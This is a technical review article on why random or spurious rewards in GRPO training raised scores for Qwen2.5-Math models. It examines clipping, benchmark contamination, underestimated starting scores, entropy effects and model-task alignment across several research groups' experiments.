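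GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, so after the first update the model no longer has the policy that wrote them. Clipping limits how far the model can move on this old evidence. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. GRPO then tries to increase

min(ρ · advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage),

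where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, consider a token that had a probability of 0.50. If its advantage is positive, GRPO stops pushing it up once its probability passes 0.60. If its advantage is negative, GRPO stops pushing it down below 0.40. The limit doesn't prevent a push back. If updates from other responses have lowered a rewarded token to 0.35, GRPO still pushes it up.

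Without clipping, the average update under coin-flip rewards would be zero, for the same reason as in the button program. With clipping, the average may not be zero, because clipping blocks some pushes and not others. Researchers disagree about whether this explains the effect of the coin flips. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards left scores unchanged when the training method had no adjustments of this kind.

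### What happened to Qwen, Llama and OLMo

Shao and colleagues concentrated on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built for mathematics. They trained it on problems from the DeepScaleR collection. Each batch contained 1,024 responses, 16 to each of 64 problems, and produced eight updates. They set ε to 0.2 and left out the penalty that GRPO often includes for moving away from the original model.

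The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 training steps, the scores were as follows:

| Reward | What earned a point | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect | The most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
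| Random | Heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Training on a single problem with its correct answer added 26.0 points. Of these rewards, only the coin flip is independent of what the model writes. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding incorrect answers helps because many of them are close to the right one, so the reward often goes to largely sound reasoning.

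The figures differ a little between versions. The earliest, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote, gave gains of 28.8 points for correct rewards, 26.5 for the majority vote, 24.6 for incorrect answers and 16.4 for format. That version's main chart showed scores after 150 steps, according to the caption in Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review. The gain for random rewards was 21.4 points in both versions. However, a separate breakdown in the June 2025 paper gives the coin-flip model a score of 65.0% after 150 steps, a gain of 15.6 points. The February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues keeps the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, as does the abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

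Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1%. Each time, accuracy fluctuated for a while, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed there as training continued. When the probability was zero, nothing changed because every advantage was zero.

The 0.1% result is surprising because so few responses are rewarded. A group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a reward, so on average about one of the 64 groups in a batch has any effect. But dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare reward count for much more. In a group with one rewarded response, that response gets an advantage of +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26.

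The training also changed how the model wrote its answers. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it had no way to run any. Asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, then wrote "output: 10.816653826391969" as if the program had run, and correctly answered 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The share of responses containing it rose above 90% under the spurious rewards and eventually reached 95.6% under the coin-flip rewards.

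Responses that used code reasoning were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) If those two rates had stayed fixed while the share of code rose to 95.6%, the score would have risen by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain from coin flips. Shao and colleagues found that, averaged over the rewards that changed the model's approach, 58% of the gain came from problems where it had switched from words to code.

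With correct rewards, code reasoning also rose at first but later declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned something more from correct rewards.

Most other models improved little or not at all with coin-flip rewards. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% and improved clearly only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and improved with informative rewards, but stayed flat or got worse with spurious ones. Neither model wrote any code before training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the coin flip. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did improve with the coin flip, but only after about 100 steps.

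### Had the model seen the test before?

MATH-500 had been public for years by the time Qwen2.5 came out. If the problems and their solutions were in the model's training data, the rewards may only have helped it recall answers it already had. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data "contamination".

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models only the beginning of each problem. One problem in MATH-500 starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and goes on to ask when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the quoted words, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

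Wu and colleagues ran this test on whole benchmarks. They counted how often a model reproduced the missing text exactly and how often it gave the right answer without seeing the full problem. For comparison they used LiveMathBench, whose May 2025 problems are newer than either model. These are the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest of problem exact | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: right answer | Llama3.1-8B: rest of problem exact | Llama3.1-8B: right answer |
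|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen answered 41.2% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 40% of each problem (first row), which is hard to explain unless it had already seen them.

AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems in each yearly set, shows a similar contrast. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Spurious rewards also raised scores more on the 2024 problems. Shao and colleagues found that coin flips added 10.2 points on that set. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than all the models they tested, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These comparisons are rough, because ten points on AIME is three problems.

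Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any existing model's training data. A program combined whole numbers up to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into random expressions of 1 to 20 steps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and, separately, on 700 ten-step expressions, and kept 300 of each for testing.

Many of the answers were long decimals, which the model almost never got exactly right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have taught it very little. The correct reward therefore gave partial credit, starting at 1 and subtracting up to 0.5 for absolute error and up to 0.5 for relative error. If the right answer was 200 and the model wrote 199.6, the reward was about 0.80.

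With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the untrained model's best result in 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. They produced slight, irregular gains on the five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the model learning the answer format, but these gains faded on the ten-step problems. When they rewarded only wrong answers, performance collapsed.

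Wu and colleagues conclude that coin flips seemed to work mainly because of contamination. They argue that if Qwen's general mathematical ability were the cause, coin flips should have helped on the new problems too. In the version published in the proceedings of AAAI 2026, an AI conference, they still hold that only accurate rewards gave steady gains.

That inference is weaker than the evidence of memorisation itself, because the new problems also test different skills from MATH-500. They require long calculations with awkward decimals, while MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and number theory. Writing code that never runs might help a model organise a geometry problem but be of little use for dividing long decimals. The arithmetic experiment therefore shows that coin-flip rewards don't improve every skill, but it doesn't show that the gain on MATH-500 came from memory. *Exploration vs Exploitation*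 (Chen et al., 2026) proposes a model of how spurious rewards could help without contamination.

Qwen may also have memorized more than a list of answers. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on common benchmark problems when the numbers in them change, so it can't just be repeating stored answers. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the problems as different stories. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* suggests that Qwen may have trained on many altered copies of such problems, with solutions that used mathematical tools. That would also be a form of contamination, but it would have taught the model a method as well as the answers.

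*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), by another group, looks for this recall inside the model. It identifies two sets of layers, which it calls the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapter, and argues that training with spurious rewards uses them to switch the model from reasoning to memorised answers. The paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But the model could also have got a question right because it had learned to put its answer in the box or had switched to code. The tests may therefore show where training changed the model without showing that all the newly correct answers were memorised.

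### A starting score that was too low

The size of a reported gain also depends on the untrained model's score. Chandak and colleagues examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the scores reported for the untrained models with those in Qwen's own releases or in a standardised evaluation called Sober Reasoning. They found that most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly evaluated untrained model.

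Chandak and colleagues list several reasons a test might understate a model's ability before training. An evaluator might use a poor prompt, stop responses too early, choose an unsuitable sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are), or fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. Training can then raise the score just by teaching the model to suit the test. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of their comparisons are not entirely fair, because Qwen's official scores come from prompts with worked examples, while some of the trained models got none. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

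Shao and colleagues' own measurements support the objection. They tried several prompts on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including one from the Sober Reasoning evaluation and one from a training project called SimpleRL-Zoo. In another test, they made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." They also placed a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text before each problem. None of this involved any training:

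| What the untrained model received | Score | Points above the default | As a share of the 21.4-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4% | 0 | 0% |
| The words "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 6.4 | 30% |
| Sober Reasoning prompt | 61.6% | 12.2 | 57% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo prompt | 63.2% | 13.8 | 64% |
| Python opening | 64.4% | 15.0 | 70% |
| Latin filler | 68.8% | 19.4 | 91% |

With the filler text, the untrained model scored within two points of the model trained on coin flips, a difference of ten problems. On a test of 500 problems, each score has a typical error of about two points from chance alone.

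The 91% is probably too high, though. Not every meaningless prompt helped, and Shao and colleagues singled this one out because it scored so well. The Sober Reasoning prompt is a fairer comparison because it simply asks the model to solve the problem and state the answer clearly. With that prompt, a low starting score accounts for 12.2 of the 21.4 points, leaving 9.2 unexplained.

This subtraction assumes that a model with a better prompt would have about the same score after training. Shao and colleagues found roughly this when they trained with three of the prompts (the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo). The starting scores differed but the final scores were similar, so a better prompt and the training seem to bring out much the same improvement.

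Part of that improvement comes from formatting. With the default prompt, the evaluation program could extract an answer from only 78.9% of responses. If the other 21.1% had been correct as often as the rest, the score would have been 62.6%, or 13.2 points higher. Rewarding the model only for putting an answer in the box added a similar 13.8 points. But some of the responses without an extractable answer were probably wrong, since the model tended to repeat itself, and the format reward also made it write more code.

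Format also cannot explain all the differences between prompts. "Math Problem:" produced fewer readable answers than the default, at 72.1%, but scored higher. The filler text produced fewer readable answers than the Sober Reasoning prompt (84.1% against 93.1%) but scored seven points higher.

### How much each objection explains

Contamination's share of the gain is harder to estimate in points. The coin-flip gain was 107 of the 500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could answer 268 of the 500 from the first 60% of their text, so memorisation could in principle account for the whole gain. But the untrained model already solved 247 problems with the default prompt, and these may include many of the memorised ones. Finding out would require checking whether the model could answer most of the 107 extra problems from partial text.

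The two objections also overlap, so their shares should not be added together. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, a standard format that marks which text comes from the user, sharply lowered the untrained model's scores. Training mostly restored the scores to their level without the template. Wu and colleagues see this as the model recovering its memories, but a critic of the evaluation could equally say that the template made the starting score too low and training corrected that. A model may know an answer from its training data but fail to give it because the prompt is unhelpful, in which case both explanations account for the same gain.

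Shao and colleagues responded mainly by adding experiments and changing their interpretation. In June 2025 they published the prompt comparisons. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post accompanying the paper, they acknowledged that different prompts can give different starting scores and make results hard to compare, but maintained that the findings held across several prompts. The main result still used the default prompt and the starting score of 49.4%.

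The 2025 abstract suggested that the training must be bringing out useful reasoning from the model's earlier training, through an unknown mechanism. The 2026 abstract instead attributes the effect to clipping and warns that random rewards can produce large gains without any "genuine capability improvements". The ICML summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new methods on several model families and include training with spurious rewards as a control. For example, a method that added 25 points to this model's score would have outperformed coin-flip rewards by only 3.6 points.

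## Whether the update rule explains the effect of coin-flip rewards

Coin-flip rewards favour no response over another, so the average update from the plain policy gradient is zero. A rise in scores must therefore come from chance, from something the training algorithm adds to that gradient, or from the model itself, if most random changes to it happen to improve its answers. Researchers have argued most about the algorithm, particularly clipping.

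### How clipping could favour common tokens

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping turns coin flips into a push toward whatever the model already tends to do. Clipping has no effect on the first of the eight updates from each batch, because the model has not changed yet. By the later updates the coin flips for other responses have moved it, and some tokens have become more than 20% likelier or less likely than when the model wrote them. GRPO then treats heads and tails differently:

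| Token's probability since the model wrote it | Heads | Tails | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has risen by more than 20% | None | Down | Down |
| Is within 20% | Up | Down | None |
| Has fallen by more than 20% | Up | None | Up |

On average, clipping therefore pulls tokens back toward their old probabilities. This affects common and rare tokens differently, so it does more than slow the model down. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, so clipping can only push it upward on average. A token with a probability of 0.02 only has to rise to 0.024 to reach its upper limit, and above that clipping pushes it down on average.

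This comparison leaves out the rare token's lower limit, which is also close, at 0.016. If the token's probability falls below that limit, it gets pushed up. Whether the token loses probability on average depends on which limit it tends to reach first. Suppose a model gives one of two options 85% and the other 15%, and earlier coin flips have shifted the preference between them by 0.24, equally likely in either direction. If the shift favours the rare option, its probability rises to 18.3%, just past its upper limit of 18%, and clipping pushes it down. If the shift goes the other way, its probability falls to 12.2%, which is still above the lower limit of 12%, so nothing pushes it back up. Averaged over the two cases, the common option gains probability.

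DAPO, which introduced an earlier training system, describes a similar effect with correct rewards. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, it attributes a model's difficulty exploring to the upper limit, which barely lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise. In the coin-flip experiments, Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the tokens in the model's responses rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

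### How much clipping takes place

Chen et al. trained the same model on the same problems, with the same learning rate, group size and 20% limit. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens and affected about 0.1% on average, or four tokens in a response of 4,096. They also calculated that the unclipped part of GRPO's objective outweighs the correction from the upper limit by at least 17 to 1. They concluded that clipping cannot supply a meaningful learning signal.

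However, the 17 to 1 ratio compares absolute sizes, and a small push that always points the same way can overtake a large one that changes direction at random. Suppose the unclipped part moves a model 17 units left or right at each update, with equal probability, while clipping always moves it one unit to the right. After n updates, the random moves typically add up to 17√n units and the steady ones to n. The two totals are equal after 289 updates, or about 36 training steps at eight updates each. After 300 steps, the random moves have typically carried the model about 830 units and the steady ones 2,400.

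Clipping would not push in the same direction on every update. If only a tenth of its effect were consistent, it would need 28,900 updates to catch up, about 12 times as many as in the whole training run. The ratio is therefore not enough to settle the question without a measurement of how consistent the push is.

It also compares the values of the two terms, although their gradients are what change the model. When a token passes a limit in the direction its advantage favours, clipping removes that token's entire gradient, even if the token is barely past the limit. The affected tokens are also unlikely to be typical, since rare tokens reach their limits soonest. Four tokens in a response could matter a good deal if one of them determines whether the model writes code, but very little if they are all choices between synonyms.

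### Training with and without the limits

The direct test is to remove clipping and see whether the gain disappears. Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. In the first, they deleted the limits from the code and kept eight updates per batch. In the other two, they made only one update per batch, so there was nothing to clip. They did this either by using all 1,024 responses at once or by collecting only the 128 that one update uses.

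In the main comparison, the run with clipping gained about 21 points and wrote more code, and none of the runs without clipping did the same within 650 steps. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a run) gave less clear results. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a steady range, but they also had much less training, with 200 updates over 200 steps instead of 1,600. The runs with the clipping limits deleted had as many updates as the clipped runs, but their scores varied enormously. They showed no meaningful improvement on average, though some reached high scores.

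Chen et al. found nearly the opposite: scores could decline with clipping and often improved without it. They also tried tighter limits of 15% and 10%, with six runs at each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones all ended at about 70%, whatever the limit. Tighter limits apply more often, so if clipping drove the improvement, they would probably change how far the model improved. Shao and colleagues' coin-flip run had ended at 70.8%, which suggests that this ceiling depends more on the model than on the clipping.

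Both groups saw unclipped runs improve, so a model can gain from coin-flip rewards without clipping. Some of the clipped runs by Chen et al. failed, so clipping does not guarantee a gain. It is still unknown whether clipping raises the average score over many runs, and by how much.

A handful of runs cannot show whether clipping explains the effect of coin-flip rewards if identical runs differ widely. Suppose their scores typically fall 10 points above or below the average. With six runs with clipping and six without, the difference would have to be about 16 points or more for an experimenter to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability would take 63 runs of each kind. Shao and colleagues report that one run takes about a day on eight A100 processors, so those 126 runs would take roughly a thousand processor-days.

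The groups also used different software, and perhaps different prompts. Chen et al. write that the earlier experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. But the default Qwen prompt that Shao and colleagues print includes it, so it is unclear whether the prompts differed in this way.

### Random rewards as a test of the algorithm

Oertell and colleagues kept the random rewards and changed the algorithm. They reasoned that random rewards make a good diagnostic test because the average score should not change. With correct rewards, nobody knows how much a model ought to improve, so a bias in the algorithm can be mistaken for learning.

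They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with four methods: RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO. Only PPO and GRPO use clipping. RLOO is the plain policy gradient with a baseline, which for each response is the average reward of the other responses in its group. If four responses earn 0, 1, 0 and 1, each rewarded response gets an advantage of 1 − 1/3 ≈ +0.67 and each of the others gets −0.67. REBEL fits the change in the responses' relative probabilities to the difference in their rewards, which approximates the natural policy gradient.

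RLOO and REBEL left the scores flat with random rewards and raised them only with correct rewards. PPO and GRPO changed the scores considerably even with random rewards. GRPO improved the model on one seed and made it worse on another.

GRPO differs from RLOO mainly by clipping and by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. With coin-flip rewards, the divided advantages still average zero, so the division alone cannot push the policy in one direction on average. Clipping is therefore the likelier source of any bias. This explanation fits well with the experiment with two equally good options, in which GRPO favoured whichever option was more likely at the start.

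Clipping explains the language-model runs less well. If it steadily pushed a model toward its common habits, different seeds should mostly have moved the model's score in the same direction. Instead, the score rose on one seed and fell on another, which looks more like chance, perhaps with a small bias.

An unbiased method keeps scores flat only on average, and single runs can still drift, as the button program does. The flat scores under RLOO and REBEL therefore also need an explanation. Small steps may have kept the drift low. Chen et al. point out that Oertell and colleagues used a fifth of the original experiments' learning rate, half their batch size, a different set of training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. These settings make it hard to compare their results with the original gain, but do not explain why PPO and GRPO moved the scores within the same study while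 RLOO and REBEL did not.

Random rewards are an imperfect test of an algorithm, because a program that never updates would pass. A single run proves little, since chance can make an unbiased method drift or hide the drift of a biased one. A small average change in behaviour can also come from the curved relationship between parameters and probabilities, rather than from a biased gradient. Experimenters can therefore usefully supplement the test on a language model with a choice between two options, because they can run it thousands of times and calculate the exact effect of curvature.

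An algorithm can also fail the test and still be worth using. Clipping, for example, is meant to keep training stable. Chen et al. trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, on random rewards without clipping. Its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 its gradients became enormous and the score dropped sharply.

### What clipping does to entropy

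Chen et al. reject clipping as the source of the gains, but they find that it affects the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the original training problems, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

They explain the rise with a theorem about a single random update without clipping. For a choice between two options, one of which has probability β, the average change in entropy is proportional to

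−[1 + (1 − 2β) · ln(β / (1 − β))].

This is negative when β lies between 0.176 and 0.824 and positive outside that range. Random updates therefore tend to make a balanced choice more lopsided and a very lopsided choice less lopsided.

The reason is that a coin flip is equally likely to shift the preference between the options either way, but the two shifts do not have equal effects on entropy. Here is what a shift of 1 does to an even choice and to a lopsided one, with entropy in bits:

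| Likelier option at the start | Entropy at the start | After a shift toward it | After a shift away from it | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.84 (at 73%) | 0.84 (at 27%) | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.14 (at 98%) | 0.54 (at 87%) | 0.34 |

An even choice can only lose entropy. At 95%, there is little entropy left to lose and much more to gain.

To see which case applied to the real model, Chen et al. sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training problems. On 358 of them, the model's choices were lopsided enough for random updates to raise entropy on average, which agrees with the rise they saw without clipping.

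Clipping interferes with these shifts. In the lopsided example, the rare option starts at 5%, so its limits are 4% and 6%. If each limit were a hard stop, the result of the same shift of 1 would be:

| Limits in force | Rare option after a rise | Rare option after a fall | Average entropy (0.286 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 1.9% | 0.340 |
| Upper only | 6% | 1.9% | 0.232 |
| Lower only | 12.5% | 4% | 0.393 |
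| Both | 6% | 4% | 0.285 |

The upper limit lowers entropy by keeping rare tokens from becoming common, and the lower limit raises it by keeping them from vanishing. A single update can carry a token past either limit, but experiments still show both effects. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found them by varying the two limits separately while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards with three seeds. A larger Qwen model trained on correct rewards gave consistent results.

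Chen et al.'s theorem for clipped training covers only the upper limit and treats a response as a single choice. It therefore explains why an upper limit can reduce entropy, but entropy might rise instead if the two limits were set differently.

Under random rewards, clipping may well lower a model's entropy by concentrating it on its usual methods, but that doesn't determine whether its answers get better. The concentration should help if those methods are good, yet Chen et al. saw scores improve both when entropy fell and when it rose. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions. With clipping, entropy fell and the score fluctuated without meaningful improvement. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse.

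### Whether stronger models lose less

Chen et al. propose another explanation for why some models gain, which they call reward misalignment. It starts from what a verifier would have taught the model. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct. The verifier's average reward is 0.75, so each correct response is 0.25 above it, and the 12 together have an advantage of 3 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). Under coin flips, the total advantage of the correct responses is zero on average. The expected damage is the difference, which is 3 here. For n correct responses in a group of G, it is

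n(G − n) / G.

Chen et al. argue that this damage shrinks as a model gets better, so stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards. But the formula gives the same value for n correct responses as for n wrong ones:

| Correct responses out of 16 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 0.94 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.94 |

Improving the model reduces the damage only once it gets more than half of its responses right. By this measure, a very weak model is as safe as a very strong one. For example, a model that gets 4 responses right loses no more than one that gets 12 right.

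A larger problem is that the formula measures how much useful signal is lost to the coin flips. A model with 15 correct responses loses little because it had little left to learn from the verifier. A smaller loss does not raise its score, and the average effect of the coin flips on its correct responses is still zero.

A second theorem in the paper does distinguish strong models from weak ones. With 12 correct responses, the coin flips withhold a reward from 6 correct responses on average and give one to 2 wrong responses. With 4 correct, these numbers are reversed. Chen et al. prove that as a model improves beyond half right, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups in which mistaken rewards outnumber withheld ones. They take this as a reason to expect improvement, but the changing mixture does not push accuracy up, because a withheld reward lowers a correct response just as much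 as a mistaken reward raises a wrong one (measured against the same group average).

The paper also uses the formula to explain why training curves were smoother for models that began near 70% accuracy than for those near 50%. The variance of the damage is n(G − n)/(4G), which gives a standard deviation of 1.00 for 8 correct responses out of 16 and 0.93 for 11. This 7% difference would be hard to see in a training curve, and the formula predicts the same smoothness for a model with only 5 correct responses.

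Stronger models may still benefit more, even if this is not the reason. In the same experiments, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved with random rewards and clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve similarly. The misalignment model tracks only the number of correct responses, so it cannot represent habits a language model might develop, such as writing code or finishing with a readable answer.

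## How the starting model and the prompts decide the outcome

Mao and colleagues tested whether the number of correct responses determines if coin flips help. If it does, two models trained on the same responses with the same coin flips should gain about equally. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its original training. The earlier version comes from the end of pre-training, after training on 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The later one had trained on another five billion tokens at the start of mid-training, a shorter stage that uses better and more task-focused text.

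Each version wrote four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. The experimenters then trained a copy of each version on one set of responses, with identical coin flips and without clipping. They did this 16 times for each set, with fresh responses and coin flips each time:

| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Score before | Average gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
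| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more on average from both sets, although the coin rewarded the same right and wrong responses for both versions. Chen et al.'s misalignment model counts only those responses, so it cannot explain the difference.

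However, most of the gain in the second row comes from one run, which reached 80%. Without it, the average gain falls from 4.5 points to 0.4. The later version did worse than the earlier one in 9 of the 16 pairs trained on the earlier version's responses, and better in 11 of 16 when it trained on its own responses. After Mao and colleagues corrected for the six statistical tests they had planned, the only difference that remained significant was that the later version's score changed more, up or down, when both versions trained on the earlier one's responses. The evidence that the later version is easier to change is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is easier to improve.

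The results also depend on the scoring, because a model sometimes answers a question and then invents another, and the main scoring program can pick up a number from the invented one. When the experimenters ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier version scored 41.5% before training and the later one 14.5%. Training then lowered the earlier version's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the responses, and raised the later one's to 38.4% or 39.3%. Training still affects the two versions differently, but by this measure it only brings the later one close to where the earlier one started.

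### How often the model can already succeed

A model may be able to solve a problem even if it usually gets it wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, measure this ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who tested Qwen for memorisation.) If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

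1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest. Both have an accuracy of 10%, but with 16 attempts at each problem, the first solves 81% of them and the second still solves 10%.

Wu and colleagues describe model–task alignment as strong when pass@k is high, and predict that random rewards help mainly where alignment is strong. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems or logic puzzles with several kinds of reward. The table shows some of the results for random rewards. Operation, Counterfactual and Logic are parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. SynLogic and BBH are other sets of reasoning problems.

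| Test | Qwen: alignment | Qwen: start and change | Llama: alignment | Llama: start and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8%, +16.7 | Weak | 32.5%, −5.7 |
| Operation | Strong | 27.2%, +26.4 | Strong | 60.4%, +8.8 |
| Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2%, +13.6 | Strong | 86.4%, +0.8 |
| SynLogic | Weak | 1.5%, +8.7 | Weak | 0.8%, −0.8 |
| BBH | Weak | 45.2%, −12.5 | Weak | 38.6%, −6.5 |
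| Logic | Weak | 8.0%, −1.2 | Weak | 28.8%, −5.2 |

The prediction mostly holds, and starting accuracy would have been a worse predictor. Qwen started with a much higher score on BBH than on Counterfactual, but its score fell on BBH and rose on Counterfactual. Two results fit the prediction less well. Qwen gained 8.7 points on SynLogic despite weak alignment, and Llama's gain on Counterfactual is so small that it could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues give no numerical cutoff between strong and weak alignment, so there is some room for judgement in classifying each case.

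Contamination is unlikely to explain the gains on Operation and Counterfactual, because neither model could exactly complete any question from these sets when given the first 80% of its text. Llama wrote no code on either set before or after training with random rewards, so a model can apparently benefit without switching to code.

Qwen's 16.7-point gain on MATH-500 is harder to reconcile with the results of Shao and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from coin-flip rewards in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. The two groups used different training algorithms, which may explain the disagreement. It could also be due to chance, since only one score was reported per condition.

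A high pass@k may predict when random rewards help, but it doesn't explain why training would favour right answers over wrong ones.

### Narrow and broad prompts

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, propose that random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits when it trains on a narrow set of prompts. The model writes its most likely responses most often, so these receive the most random rewards. Repeating the same few prompts then makes the model more and more certain of those responses. If they are good, its score rises. On a broad set of prompts, the rewards instead encourage all kinds of behaviour at once, and the model gradually loses what it has learned.

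Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of prompts, with rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The narrow set had 100 maths problems, and the broad set had 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Training on the narrow set raised the model's maths scores. With the broad set, the model barely improved on the MATH benchmark and got worse on problems from the AMC, an American school maths competition. The model's entropy stayed low with the narrow set but jumped at the first training step with the broad one.

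They then trained OLMo 3, whose scores do not usually rise with random rewards. The broad prompt set for this model mixed maths, coding and instruction-following. After about 400 steps, entropy rose sharply and the model did much worse on every test. Its original responses became less likely in all three subjects, equally for training prompts and new ones. Entropy took longer to rise in versions of OLMo 3 that had started with more fine-tuning.

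With 100 maths prompts, entropy fell slightly and the damage was mostly limited to maths:

| Test | What it covers | Before | After about 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 86% | 32% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 65% | 62% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 79% | 77% |

Clay and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen and OLMo to each model's starting accuracy. This is hard to accept because OLMo already got 86% of the GSM8K problems right. If training had only made OLMo commit to its usual answers, it should have stayed accurate on most of them. Training may instead have strengthened some other habit, such as a way of writing that leads to wrong or unreadable answers. A model also doesn't need high starting accuracy to improve. Mao and colleagues trained a late mid-training version of OLMo-3-7B on coin flips, and its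 average score on simple arithmetic problems rose from 30% to 48%.

The argument about common responses also leaves out accidental penalties, which fall mostly on the same responses. As a toy example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. If it trains on random rewards under the plain policy gradient, with small steps, drift alone gives it about a 65% chance of reaching the point where it gives the right answer 99% of the time before it reaches the point where it gives the wrong one 99% of the time.

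Drift usually sharpens the model toward the answer it already prefers, but in this example its average accuracy falls from 80% to about 65%. If it had started at 20%, its average accuracy would have risen to about 35%. Drift alone therefore doesn't give strong models an advantage on average. They gain one only if something else favours good responses, such as clipping that protects common responses or a habit that helps with many problems at once.

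The experiment also doesn't show which kind of narrowness matters, because the two sets differ in subject, in size and in how often the model sees each prompt. Shao and colleagues obtained their gain with 64 maths problems at every step, so a set as small as 100 does not seem necessary. Clay and colleagues report no repeat runs for these tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### Random questions with a maths instruction

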